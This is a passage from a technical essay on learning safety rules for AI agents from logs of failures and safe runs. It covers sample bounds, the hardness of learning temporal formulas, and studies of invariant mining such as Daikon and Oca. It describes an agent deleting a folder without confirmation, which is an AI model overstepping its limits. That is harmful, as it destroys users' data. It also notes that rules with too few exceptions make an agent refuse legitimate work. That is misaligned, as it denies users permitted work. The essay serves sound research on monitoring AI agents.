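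Without the near misses, three rules fit the four failures: no deletion, no unconfirmed action, and no unconfirmed deletion. Further failures can't rule any of them out, because every failure under the true rule is an unconfirmed deletion, which all three rules block.

The elimination works this quickly only because the rules are simple lists. If a rule may forbid any set of the 32 possible combinations of features, the six traces settle six combinations and leave the other 26 open, so about 67 million rules (2²⁶) still fit. Such a rule can treat each combination separately, so knowing that deletions are wrong at night and in the afternoon gives no information about deletions inside the workspace in the afternoon.

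The log of the failed run may already contain some near misses. Before the agent deleted the folder, it may have read it through the same script, at the same hour and without asking. If people judge that this was acceptable, they have the second near miss in the table without looking at any other run. The tasks behind the failures in *AgentGuard* might offer such material, since each places one deliberately troublesome step among legitimate ones. But someone first has to work out which step was wrong, and a run in which the agent never asked for confirmation can't show what would have been acceptable after asking.

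### What can replace the missing label

Roy and colleagues learn a formula from safe traces alone, using two restrictions in place of unsafe examples. The user sets a maximum formula size, and the algorithm looks for a formula within that limit that allows every safe trace it is given and is as strict as possible. This means that no other such formula rules out all the same traces and more. Strictness excludes "true", which allows every trace, and the size limit excludes a formula that just lists the examples. The algorithm starts with "true" and keeps looking for a stricter formula until none is left.

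A developer could apply the same idea to failures by looking for the tightest description of them and forbidding whatever matches it. This rule would allow unfamiliar behaviour, so it would be likely to miss unsafe actions that don't resemble past failures. A tight fit to safe traces is more likely to cause false alarms, because it blocks unfamiliar behaviour even when that behaviour is safe.

In the example with five features, the tightest rule is the list of all the features that the failures share. After one failure, the list contains all five. After the three varied failures, it contains only "deletes" and "no confirmation", which is correct, and the developer needed no safe traces to get there. So failures alone can be enough, provided that people intend the narrowest rule that fits. A company that wants to ban all deletions could have the same four failures in its log if its agents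 never asked for confirmation. It would get the same rule, which would wrongly allow confirmed deletions.

The method also assumes that the failures are all of one kind. Suppose the log contains the original failure and another in which the agent ran a script at night that published a password along with a post the user had confirmed. The two failures share only "script" and "night", so the tightest single rule bans scripts at night. That rule blocks harmless work and misses both kinds of failure when they happen in the afternoon.

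There may also be several tightest rules. With one failure and a limit of two features per rule, ten pairs of features fit, and none of the ten rules is narrower than another. Roy and colleagues' algorithms return one of the tightest formulas without ranking them. The size limit can also make the rules too broad. If the developer allows only one feature per rule, even the varied failures leave "no deletion" and "no unconfirmed action", both too broad.

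Their experiments suggest that the tightest fit is hard to reach even with plentiful data. They generated 10,000 traces from each of 12 common LTL formulas and tried to recover a formula from each set. The faster of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the original in five cases. In the other seven, its formula allowed some traces that the original excluded. The researchers had capped the running time and used a shortcut that doesn't guarantee the tightest formula, so better computation might help.

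It would not change what the formulas mean, though. Roy and colleagues used traces of a simulated drone to obtain the rule "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". This describes how the drone flew, but the traces don't show whether turning without rolling would be dangerous or was merely something this drone never did. A tight description of failures can include incidental features in the same way.

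Templates are another substitute for safe examples. Neider and Roy describe methods in which the user supplies part of a formula and the algorithm fills the gaps. A developer might supply ¬delete W ? ("no deletion before …") and let the algorithm find the missing event. This excludes "forbid everything", but it assumes that the right rule has the template's form. It can also leave many candidates. If the log has 20 other predicates and only three were true at any point up to the deletion, the remaining 17 all fit the gap. "No deletion before a backup" and "no deletion before sending a report" would both block the failure, so the developer still needs a safe trace, or some knowledge of what backups are for, to choose between them.

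A language model can supply that kind of knowledge. Given the log, it would probably suggest the backup, because it has learned from many texts why people make backups. In effect, it fills in safe examples that nobody recorded. The rules in *AgentGuard* contain explicit exceptions even though they were derived only from failure traces, so the exceptions presumably come partly from background knowledge. If the rules have too few exceptions, the agent will refuse legitimate work.

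Using a model in this way assumes that its judgements of acceptable behaviour match those of the people responsible for the agent. The hospital and the research laboratory that disagree about automatic changes to medication could give a model the same failure log. Unless they also described what they permit, the model would have no basis for writing them different rules.

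## How many examples does it take to find the right rule?

Six traces were enough to identify the rule about unconfirmed deletion because five of them each differed from the recorded failure in exactly one feature. With 20 features, the same method takes 21 traces. An ordinary log rarely contains such a set, because an agent's runs depend on the tasks its users give it. A developer who learns from these runs as they come will usually need many more, and can use statistics to estimate how many.

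### A bound for random traces

The estimate comes from the "probably approximately correct" model. Suppose that a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, that the list includes the right one, and that the learner returns any candidate that judges all its traces correctly. It has enough traces if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of labeled traces, which the developer draws independently from a single source, such as all the agent's runs.
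- |H| is the number of candidate rules, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- ε is the highest error rate the developer will accept. A rule's error rate is the share of traces from that source that it misjudges, counting false alarms and misses together.
- δ is the risk the developer will accept of ending up with a rule whose error rate is higher than ε.

A rule with an error rate above ε judges one random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m traces correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the traces is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the version for a single rule fixed before testing, where ln|H| is zero and 60 random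 tests are enough for 5% error and 95% confidence.

If each rule lists some of 20 features and forbids any event that has all the listed features, |H| is 2²⁰, about a million. At 5% error and 95% confidence (ε = δ = 0.05), the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, about 338 traces. A rule with exceptions can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That gives 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, which need about 500 traces. The increase is modest because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

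If the traces are well chosen, 21 are enough for either class. Even with exceptions allowed, the first failure leaves only 2²⁰ candidates, and changing one feature at a time then shows which of the 20 matter. These 21 traces identify the exact rule, whereas 338 random ones guarantee only that the rule is probably at least 95% accurate. Roy and Huang found a similar gap for LTL formulas. Their program starts with ten random traces, then repeatedly picks a trace on which two remaining formulas disagree and has a simulated teacher label it. For formulas of size 7, it needed about 21 labels on average to find the right one among up to 5.1 million candidates, compared with the 369 given by the bound.

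Fewer random traces than the bound requires may be enough, because it adds up the chances of being fooled by each bad rule as if no two rules ever failed on the same trace, and similar rules usually do. Suppose the right rule lists two of the 20 features, each feature is present in half of all runs independently of the others, and the learner lists every feature that all the failures share. An irrelevant feature stays on the list until a failure occurs without it. A random run is a failure with probability 1/4 and lacks the feature with probability 1/2, so the feature survives m runs with probability (7/8)^m. After 45 runs, the chance that any of the 18 irrelevant features is still on the list is below 5%, so the learner probably has the exact rule. The bound requires 338 runs for an approximate one.

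*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) also reports a theoretical bound much larger than the few hundred examples that worked well in practice. The paper covers signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical measurements such as speed. Its method learns from labeled formulas instead of labeled traces, so the numbers don't carry over to rule mining.

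The bound is too optimistic in assuming that the labels are correct and that the list includes a right rule. Without those assumptions, the standard bound becomes m ≥ (1/2ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)), or about 3,500 traces for the rules without exceptions. Even then, it guarantees only that each rule's error rate on the log is within five percentage points of its true error rate. The traces also have to be independent, so repeated runs of the same script are a problem.

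### Failure logs are not random samples

The most important assumption is that the log and the agent's future runs come from the same source. A log of failures violates this assumption because a run enters the log only if somebody notices the harm and reports it. Users who lose their own files may post about it, while a company whose agent exposed a password may prefer to keep quiet.

If every report comes from a Windows user, a spurious rule that applies only on Windows can fit the log perfectly, no matter how long the log gets, and still miss every failure on Linux. The bound still holds, but it applies to future reports, and the developer wanted to know about future runs.

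A biased log can still guarantee a maximum error rate in deployment if the bias is limited. If no kind of run is more than c times as common in deployment as in the log, a rule's error rate in deployment is at most c times its error rate on the log. For example, suppose half the log consists of failures and half of safe runs, and each half is a fair sample of its kind. Safe runs make up nearly all of deployment, so c is about 2, and a 5% error rate on the log could become 10%. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, then in 100,000 runs the rule could block nearly 10,000 safe ones to catch 100 harmful ones.

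The developer can correct for a bias of known size. If the log keeps every failure and a random 1% of safe runs, counting each safe run 100 times restores the right proportions. But reweighting cannot restore failures that nobody reported. If failures occur on Linux in deployment but the log has none, c is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Drawing a random sample of all runs removes the bias, but harm is rare, so the sample may contain no harmful runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, 338 random runs have a 71% chance of containing none, and a rule so narrow that it never fires would then fit the whole sample. That rule's error rate is only 0.1%, far below the 5% in the calculation above. To exclude such rules, the developer has to require a much lower error rate. At 0.01%, the bound for 2²⁰ rules rises to about 168,600 traces. About 169 of these would be harmful, and the resulting rule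 could still miss one harmful run in ten.

This is a good reason to collect failures separately. If 338 failures were a random sample of all failures, a rule that blocked all 338 would probably miss no more than 5% of future failures. The developer would also need a sample of safe runs to measure false alarms. A random sample of failures would still be hard to get, because incident reports are not random.

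Roy and Huang's experiments show how little random testing can reveal about a rule. They tested 135 wrong formulas on runs of random actions in small simulated worlds, including a taxi and a set of rooms with locked doors. The first 60 tests exposed three of the 135 formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that escaped misjudged at most about 0.2% of random runs, so they were excellent by the standard of the bound. But an agent pursuing a goal doesn't act at random, and it could much more often reach situations where a formula is wrong.

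### Which formulas can traces pin down?

The bound also applies to rules about sequences, once someone has counted the possible rules. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) covers formulas built with F, G, X, "and" and "or", for traces in which every step is one of s kinds of event. It shows that at most (4s + 20)^k of these formulas have size k or less, counting repeated parts separately. With 20 kinds of event, that is 100^k. For formulas up to size 7, the bound is about 705 traces at 5% error and 95% confidence, and each further unit of size adds about 92 traces.

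Learning a finite automaton takes more examples. The automaton reads a trace step by step, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the trace based on its final state. There are at most q^(qs) × 2^q automata with q states and s kinds of event. For five states and 20 kinds of event, the bound is about 3,350 traces.

These figures guarantee a low error rate, which is weaker than finding the right formula. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, study when a finite set of labeled traces identifies a formula exactly, meaning that every formula in the same class that fits the traces is equivalent to it. For example, in the class of formulas whose only operators are X and ∧, delete ∧ X delete ("the first two steps are deletions") needs three traces: one where both steps are deletions, one where only the first is, and one where only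 the second is. This matches the earlier pattern, with three traces for two conditions.

The classification covers every choice of operators from U ("until"), F ("eventually"), F̂ ("eventually", starting from the next step), X ("next"), ∧, ∨, ¬, ⊤ ("true") and ⊥ ("false") that includes at least one time operator. Each choice defines a class of formulas. If there are at least two predicates, finite traces can uniquely identify every formula in a class exactly when the class's operators all belong to one of six sets.

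| Allowed operators | A formula in the class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F̂, X, ∧, ⊤ | delete ∧ X delete | The first two steps are deletions. |
| F, ∨, ⊤, ⊥ | F (delete ∨ send) | The agent deletes or sends something at some point. |
| F, ¬, ⊤, ⊥ | ¬F delete | The agent never deletes anything. |
| F, F̂, X, ⊤ | X F delete | There is a deletion at the second step or later. |
| X, ¬ | ¬X delete | The second step, if there is one, is not a deletion. |
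| F̂, ¬ | ¬F̂ delete | There is no deletion after the first step. |

Classes that contain "until" always fail, and so do classes that contain "and", "or" and "not" together. Of the three rules a developer might have drawn from the September deletion, only "never delete a folder with its contents" belongs to one of the six classes. The rule about staying inside the task's folder needs "not" and "or", and the rule about making a backup first needs "until".

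One of the paper's counterexamples applies to unconfirmed deletion. The formula F (delete ∧ unconfirmed) describes the failures, in which the agent deletes something without confirmation at some step. A rival formula requires a deletion, then an unconfirmed action at the same step or later, then a deletion at that step or later, and so on for n rounds. Every trace with an unconfirmed deletion satisfies the rival, because all n rounds can happen at that one step. A safe trace satisfies it only if confirmed deletions alternate with other, unconfirmed actions for at least n steps. If n exceeds the length of the longest safe trace in the log, the rival classifies every trace in the log correctly. A rule based on it would produce false alarms only on long runs that the log didn't cover. A longer log can exclude this rival, but not one with a larger n.

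A learner that prefers small formulas would never choose such a rival, so the result is less damaging than it first appears. Ten Cate and colleagues also consider a weaker notion, the characteristic sample, which is a set of traces from which one particular learner returns the right formula and keeps returning it whatever correctly labeled traces the developer adds. They prove that every LTL formula has a characteristic sample for some learner. The proof relies on Gold's method, in which the learner goes through a fixed list of all formulas and returns the first that fits the traces. Only finitely many formulas come before the right one, so the sample needs just one trace to eliminate each of them. If the list were in a different order, the learner might return a different rule from the same traces.

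These samples can be very large. Gold's method may need exponentially many traces. Other learners need only a polynomial number, but that count ignores the length of the traces. Ten Cate and colleagues include length by translating the formula into an automaton, which gives an upper limit that is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. They also show that some formulas of size proportional to n need automata with at least 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. They leave open whether a method that avoids automata could use smaller samples. All these results concern the worst case, and small formulas can be much easier, as the 21 labels in Roy and Huang's experiments show.

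People could also label patterns that each stand for infinitely many traces. Two patterns are enough to distinguish F (delete ∧ unconfirmed) from all other LTL formulas over those two predicates. One covers every trace that contains an unconfirmed deletion, and the other covers every trace that doesn't. People could label both in seconds, but anyone who thought to present these two patterns has practically written the rule already.

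### Finding the formula

Even if a log contains enough information, the learner still has to find a formula that fits it. The limit of 705 traces is manageable, but it is for a class of up to 100⁷ formulas, or 100 trillion. Doubling the permitted formula size from 7 to 14 roughly doubles the trace limit and squares the maximum number of formulas.

Mascle and colleagues show that this is a genuine obstacle for many classes of formula. Their problem is to decide, given two sets of finite traces and a number k, whether some formula of size at most k is true of every trace in the first set and false of every trace in the second. The formulas may use any chosen subset of F, G, X, "and" and "or", but neither "until" nor "not". For a fixed set of event types, the problem is NP-complete if the subset contains any of these pairs:

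- X and "and"
- X and "or"
- F and "and"
- G and "or"

For all other subsets, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP-complete problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Two event types are enough to make the problem hard for the pairs with X, and three for the other pairs. If the number of event types can grow with the log, the problem also becomes NP-complete with only F and "or".

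The proof for F and "or" shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each failure contains several suspicious kinds of action and a safe run contains none of them. The rule "eventually one of these actions happens" describes the failures if its list includes at least one suspicious action from each failure. Finding the shortest such list is the hitting set problem, a classic NP-complete problem. With 100 kinds of action, there are about 17 trillion lists of ten.

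*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that learning formulas is NP-complete for LTL and two related logics if there is no limit on the number of binary operators (those that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until"). With a limit, the difficulty depends on the logic. Automata are harder in at least one respect. As Mascle and colleagues recount, Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of traces is NP-hard. In 1993 Pitt and Warmuth showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an automaton whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

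Accepting a formula somewhat larger than the smallest helps in some classes of LTL. For formulas built only from X and "and", a polynomial-time algorithm always finds one at most three times the smallest size. Fijalkow and Lagarde claimed in 2021 that no such algorithm could beat a factor of about log n, where n is the number of traces, but the later paper corrects this. For formulas built only from F and "and", when the number of event types can grow, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor slightly below ln n unless P = NP.

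NP-completeness doesn't prevent a program from finding small formulas, but the time and memory required rise quickly. With only three predicates, Roy and Huang's program took about eight seconds on average to search formulas up to size 8. When the limit was raised to 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Describing agent logs can easily require dozens of predicates. Seven of the 13 methods in Neider and Roy's survey still guarantee a smallest formula, while the two that rely on neural networks give no guarantees.

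*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster tool, Bolt, which gives up the guarantee. Bolt tries every formula up to size 8, counting formulas as one if they behave identically on the log. If none fits, it combines its stored formulas with only "and" and "or", keeping the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If this also fails, it splits the traces into smaller groups, solves each group separately and joins the results. At the extreme, each group has one safe and one violating trace, and the final formula is an overfitted list of differences between pairs of traces.

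Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 benchmark tasks within 60 seconds each, compared with 11,468 for the previous leading tool of its kind, and its formulas were on average only 1% larger than the smallest that any of the tested tools found. It did much worse when it had to separate a single trace from slightly altered copies of it, solving 304 of 500 tasks. Every altered copy in these tasks has the opposite label, so a fitting formula may have to describe the original trace in great detail. That requirement, rather than near misses in general, may explain the lower success rate. Bathie and colleagues scored the tools on speed and formula size but did not test whether the formulas judged new traces correctly, so a tool could score perfectly with spurious rules.

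## What happened when software engineers mined rules from program runs?

Software engineers have mined rules from program runs for about 25 years. Several groups have checked the rules and usually found that most were incorrect, even though ordinary programs are easier to mine than agents in several ways.

The best-known tool, Daikon, looks for invariants, which in this literature are conditions that hold whenever a program reaches a particular point, such as the start or end of a procedure. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works. An engineer runs the program on a set of tests, while added code records the values of the variables at each point. Daikon has a fixed list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x < y" and "y = ax + b". It generates a large number of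 candidates by filling in each template with every suitable variable, pair or triple of variables. It drops any candidate that even one record contradicts, and reports the remaining candidates that the tests have checked often enough.

In an early trial, the researchers ran Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the first N numbers in an array, using 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Daikon recovered the textbook's whole formal specification, including that the result equals the sum of the array. But it also reported that N lies between 7 and 13, whereas the textbook requires only that N is not negative. When the researchers drew the lengths from a different distribution, Daikon no longer reported that range.

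Daikon also reported an invariant that is harder to classify, that N equals the length of B. The textbook had left this out, although its program depends on it. But the same code could add up just the first part of a longer array, and tests that used it this way would have eliminated the invariant. Whether the invariant is spurious depends on what people want the program for.

Daikon has a statistical filter that estimates how likely a pattern would be to appear by chance in random data and hides the likely coincidences. The filter doesn't remove the limits of 7 and 13. If all lengths from 0 to 20 were equally likely, the probability that 100 arrays would all have 7 to 13 elements would be (1/3)¹⁰⁰, so the pattern in the tests is certainly not a coincidence, but it has nothing to do with what the program should accept.

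*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version with 75 templates and gives a similar example. Daikon reported that the items in a program's stack are never null (a placeholder for "nothing"), but this was true only because the tests never stored a null. The researchers consider the report valuable anyway because it shows the programmer what the tests lack. That is reasonable if a person reads the output, but software that enforced the invariant would block harmless programs that stored a null.

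### Do better tests give better rules?

In *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference* (2017), Chircop, Colombo and Micallef wrote a 1,549-line banking system, a specification of how it should behave, and 140 tests. They ran Daikon with nine combinations of these tests and compared the invariants it inferred with the specification. The table shows four of the nine combinations. Unit tests check small pieces of the program separately, and integration tests check how the pieces work together.

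| Tests | Instructions run | Specification found | Invariants correct | Incorrect invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 unit tests, invalid requests | 14.4% | 20.5% | 26.7% | 517 |
| 37 unit tests, valid requests | 22.2% | 48.9% | 31.3% | 982 |
| 50 integration tests, valid requests | 70.0% | 93.1% | 29.6% | 2,028 |
| All 140 tests | 91.2% | 97.9% | 27.7% | 2,340 |

With more thorough tests, Daikon found almost the whole specification, but the share of its invariants that were correct hardly changed, and the number of incorrect ones more than quadrupled. Coverage measures which code the tests run, but not how varied their inputs are. When tests reach a new part of the program, Daikon reports invariants there too, and most of them are wrong if the tests use only a few values. For example, one invariant was that an amount of money is always 200, 100 or 50, because the tests used only those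 amounts.

Chircop and colleagues recommend using many different inputs, but they did not test this advice. Their evidence comes from one small program they wrote themselves, so the exact percentages may not mean much. Still, the result agrees with the array example, in which a different distribution of lengths removed the spurious limits without any change to the program.

Over the nine runs, Daikon also found 311 correct invariants that were missing from the researchers' specification of 917, a benefit the table doesn't show. But it never found the rule for withdrawals, which requires a valid user, an open session, an existing and open account, a positive amount and sufficient funds. This is the most obvious safety rule for a bank, but it combines too many variables for Daikon's templates.

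### Replacing the templates with a language model

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) presents Oca, a tool that gets its candidate invariants from a language model. Oca gives the model the code of a procedure, along with the documentation, variables and other procedures of its class (the unit of code that contains it). It requests up to five invariants at a time, inserts them into the program and runs the project's existing tests. It reports every invariant that the tests checked at least once and never contradicted. As with Daikon, an invariant can therefore survive because the tests are too narrow.

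For example, one procedure in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a collection of items to another type. Oca reported that the procedure returns the collection unchanged if it already has an acceptable type. Daikon reported only that the procedure does not change one internal variable.

The researchers sampled 50 invariants from each tool, covering 19 procedures in six open-source Java projects. They spread the sample across the projects and across procedures that the tests had exercised to different degrees. One author rewrote Daikon's invariants in Oca's notation and removed anything that identified the tool. Two others then judged independently whether each invariant followed from the program's logic and the programmer's evident intent, or merely happened to hold in the tests. They agreed on 89 of the 100 (a kappa of 0.78), and a third author settled the rest. The three judged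 38 of Daikon's 50 invariants false (76%), compared with nine of Oca's (18%).

With samples of 50, the true shares could plausibly range from 63% to 86% for Daikon and from 10% to 31% for Oca, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The blinding was probably imperfect, because some of Oca's invariants call a project's own procedures, which Daikon's cannot do. Daikon was also at a disadvantage on three of the six projects, where recording every event took too long or made it crash. The researchers recorded only some events on those projects, so Daikon could keep a false invariant if the event that would have contradicted it was missing.

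Daikon did much better in tests on Java programs reported in Ernst and colleagues' 2007 paper. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove statements about code, proved over 95% of Daikon's invariants. A proof shows that the code always satisfies a condition, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the code to do so. Still, the contrast with 76% suggests that the share of false invariants depends heavily on the programs, the tests and the standard of judgment.

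Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the invariants could expose real bugs. They took the five latest bugs from each of five Java projects in Defects4J, a collection of bugs that includes the program before and after each fix. For each bug, they ran both tools on the faulty version without the tests that reveal the bug. They counted the bug as exposed if those tests violated at least one inferred invariant that the fixed version satisfied in all its tests. In one case, both tools had inferred that a sum of squared errors is never negative, but the revealing test produced about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵ because of a rounding error.

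Oca exposed nine of the 25 bugs and Daikon exposed four. Most of this difference comes from one project, Collections, where Oca exposed all five bugs and Daikon one. On the other four projects, Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon three. The 25 bugs are also not a random sample, because the researchers left out most of Defects4J when Daikon's recorder crashed or ran out of time. The evidence that Oca's invariants are more often correct is much stronger than the evidence that they expose more bugs.

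### Why background knowledge helped

A language model that reads the array program is unlikely to propose that N lies between 7 and 13, because neither the code nor its documentation suggests such limits, and the model has presumably learned from many other programs that arrays can have any length. Daikon proposes every range that fits the tests. On the six projects, it reported 498,100 invariants and Oca reported 20,518, partly because Oca requested at most five at a time. When a tool tries more candidates, more of them can fit the tests by accident.

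Another experiment by Arvan and colleagues suggests that the kind of information the model receives matters too. They compared six ways of describing a procedure to the model and counted how many invariants survived the tests. The most, 20,518, survived when the description included the surrounding class. With the procedure's code alone, 19,273 survived, and adding examples of inputs and outputs recorded during a test run reduced that number to 18,804.

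Trivial invariants survive easily, so the number of survivors is a poor measure of quality, and the researchers also read the results for ten procedures. The recorded examples sometimes led the model to propose conditions about the particular values it had seen, such as numeric ranges, which is the kind of mistake Daikon makes. Ten procedures is a very small sample, but the finding suggests that a language model asked to write a rule from a log of agent failures may concentrate on details of those runs.

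The experiments do not separate the effect of background knowledge from that of Oca's other advantages, such as its ability to express more kinds of conditions. The projects are also well known, so the model may have seen their code, and later fixes to it, during training. Agents that work inside a company often deal with files and procedures that no model has seen. However, Oca used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and current models might propose better invariants.

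### Testing rules on other people's programs

Oca, Daikon and the study by Chircop and colleagues all derived invariants from the same program that the invariants described. Rules for agents have to work on new tasks, so a closer comparison is a study that applied existing rules to unfamiliar programs. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues did this for 200 open-source Java projects in *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016) and extended the work in 2019.

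The rules concern Java's standard library, which almost every Java program uses. Other researchers had written 182 by hand, from sentences in the official documentation about what programmers must or should do. A mining program had produced another 17 from large collections of traces. Legunsen and colleagues ran each project's tests while monitoring software raised an alert whenever the program broke any of the rules. At least two people inspected most of the alerts and decided whether the code had a real bug. When they thought it did, they usually sent the developers a proposed fix.

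| Rules | Alerts inspected | Unclear | Real bugs | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 written by hand | 652 | 12 | 110 | 530 | 82.81% |
| 17 mined | 200 | 10 | 4 | 186 | 97.89% |

The percentages leave out the unclear cases, so they are shares of 640 and 190 alerts. They also leave out a much larger number of alerts from rules that the researchers had already set aside. The project developers' tests triggered 5,263 alerts from the hand-written rules, and the researchers inspected 533 of them. (The other 119 in the table came from automatically generated tests.) The 4,730 alerts they skipped came from 21 rules that they considered broken, unable to find real bugs or certain to cause false alarms. One of these rules raised 2,348 alerts. If all the skipped alerts were false alarms, the share of false alarms for the developers' tests would be about 98%, roughly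 the same as for the mined rules.

Legunsen and colleagues selected the mined rules even more strictly, keeping 17 of the 223 that the mining program had produced. They dropped the rest for being too complicated to understand, dealing with graphics libraries that few of the projects used, or requiring unrelated actions to happen in a certain order. The two percentages therefore come from very different selections, so we can't use them to measure how much worse mining is than writing rules by hand.

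The figures also depend on one project, the date library Joda-Time, which contributed 40 of the 110 real bugs. Many of these were the same mistake repeated in similar test code. Without Joda-Time, 87% of the alerts from hand-written rules would be false alarms. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a follow-up by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, covered 18 larger projects and 161 of the hand-written rules. The researchers inspected all 742 alerts this time, and about 87% of those they could classify were also false alarms.

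These figures are shares of alerts, not of safe runs. Half of the 200 projects had no alerts from the rules that the researchers inspected, so a rule could produce mostly false alarms and still rarely interrupt anyone. Nobody searched for bugs that the rules had failed to catch, so the study doesn't measure how many they missed. The hand-written rules were useful despite their false alarms. The researchers reported 95 distinct bugs, nearly all found with those rules, and developers accepted or fixed 76 of them. Of the four alerts from mined rules that led to real bugs, three pointed to bugs that the hand-written rules had already found.

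### Why the hand-written rules did badly

One of the rules concerns iterators, which let a program go through a collection one item at a time. It requires the program to check that there is a next item before asking for it. Papers on rule mining often use this rule as their standard example, yet 150 of its 154 classified alerts were false alarms. Programmers often know without this check that the collection contains an item, for instance because they have just added one or checked that the size isn't zero. They want to avoid asking for an item that doesn't exist, and the prescribed check is only one way to do that.

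One of the mined rules was almost identical and had a similar share of false alarms. It also wrongly forbade a program from making the check twice in a row. Checking twice is harmless, but it was presumably rare or absent in the traces the rule was mined from.

Other hand-written rules were too broad because they ignored an exception. One forbids changing a table while going through its entries. Adding an entry at that point can make the program fail, but replacing an existing entry's value is fine, and all nine alerts the researchers inspected were false alarms. Another rule requires a program to flush a data stream (write out any data still waiting in memory) before reading the result. This was the most productive rule in the study, with 55 real bugs in 123 alerts. In one project, though, the rule was correct but the predicate used to detect flushing recognised only certain ways of calling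 it. The program had already flushed the stream when the alert was raised, so the developer rejected the proposed fix.

The people who wrote these rules consulted the official documentation, yet the rules still mostly flagged acceptable code. Hand-written rules are therefore a poor standard for judging mined ones. A mining program that reproduced the iterator rule perfectly would score well by that standard, but the rule would mostly give developers false alarms.

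### Choosing better traces

Legunsen and colleagues found seven earlier papers on mining that reported how often their alerts were false alarms. The figures ranged from 0% to 73.9%, and only two of the papers had confirmed the bugs with the programs' developers. One of the lowest figures, 5%, came from an early version of a method that Le Goues and Weimer published in full in 2012 in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*.

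Software engineers mined rules of the form "after a, b must eventually happen", such as "after opening a file, close it". In LTL this is G (a → F b). The rule has no bad prefix, meaning that no run can break it at any finite point because b could still happen later, so software can't use it to block anything. The engineers took their traces from possible paths through the source code, up to 30 per procedure, rather than from recordings of actual runs. The basic way to mine such rules is to count how often b follows a. On a million lines of Java, one program that did this proposed 2,808 rules, of which 13 were real. A later program by Weimer and a colleague also considered how the code handles errors. It proposed 649 rules, of which 69 were real, so 89% were false.

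Le Goues and Weimer argued that these programs wrongly trusted all code equally. If a rule is real, code that breaks it contains a bug, so it should generally be worse code than the code that follows the rule. If the rule is spurious, there should be no such difference. They estimated the quality of each trace with seven measures:

- how recently and how often programmers had changed the code
- how much of the project its last author had written
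- how much of it was copied from elsewhere
- how readable it was, according to a model trained on people's ratings
- whether the path was logically possible
- how often the program would probably take the path
- how many other paths the same procedure, class and project contained

One real rule in their data requires a program that gets permission to read some data to report later that it has finished. Paths that followed this rule had a predicted frequency of 39%, compared with 4% for paths that broke it. For a spurious rule with a similar count, the predicted frequency was 31% for paths that followed it and 58% for paths that broke it.

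Le Goues and Weimer then gave the older mining program only some of the traces from 12 projects. With all the traces, it found 86 real rules. It found just as many with the best 45%, but only 58 with a random 45%. It found 65% of the real rules with the best quarter of the traces, 43% with a random quarter, and 2% with the worst quarter. The choice of traces mattered more than their number. The comparison somewhat favors the best traces, because they had used rules from the same projects to decide how to weight the seven measures.

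Selecting traces reduced the average share of false rules only slightly, from 89% with random traces to 85% with the best ones. A new mining program that combined the quality measures with the older counts reduced it more, to 63%. The researchers trained this program on rules that people had labeled as real or false. It found 72% as many real rules as the older program. The results were nearly the same in cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the program on nine tenths of the labeled rules and tested it on the rest. However, they divided the rules at random, so rules from one project could appear in both parts. The test therefore doesn't show how well the program would do on a new project.

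They also tuned a version to put avoiding false rules ahead of almost everything else. Only one of its rules (3%) was false, but it found only about a third as many real rules as the older program. The false rule was that a program which begins a database transaction must later commit it (make its changes permanent). A program may cancel the transaction instead. In the code they studied, good programs nearly always committed, so the quality measures could not distinguish what programmers usually do from what they have to do.

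### What carries over to agents

The effect of narrow tests should carry over to agents, since it doesn't depend on what kind of program produced the traces. Le Goues and Weimer's results also suggest that developers should choose traces carefully, but most of their measures of quality rely on source code and its history. For agent runs, a developer would need other signs of quality, such as whether a person reviewed the run.

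But these miners learned mostly from normal behaviour, so their spurious rules cause false alarms. Daikon's limits of 7 and 13, for example, would wrongly flag longer arrays. The same limits learned from failures would let harmful actions through. If an agent deleted between 7 and 13 files in every recorded failure, a rule that forbids only deletions in that range would let it delete 5,000.

Learning from normal runs also makes it easy to discard bad candidate invariants, because a single acceptable run that contradicts an invariant eliminates it. Software projects usually have hundreds of acceptable runs, because programmers write tests that specify what the result should be. An agent's log doesn't specify this, so a person has to judge which runs were acceptable or try to refute the rules in some other way.

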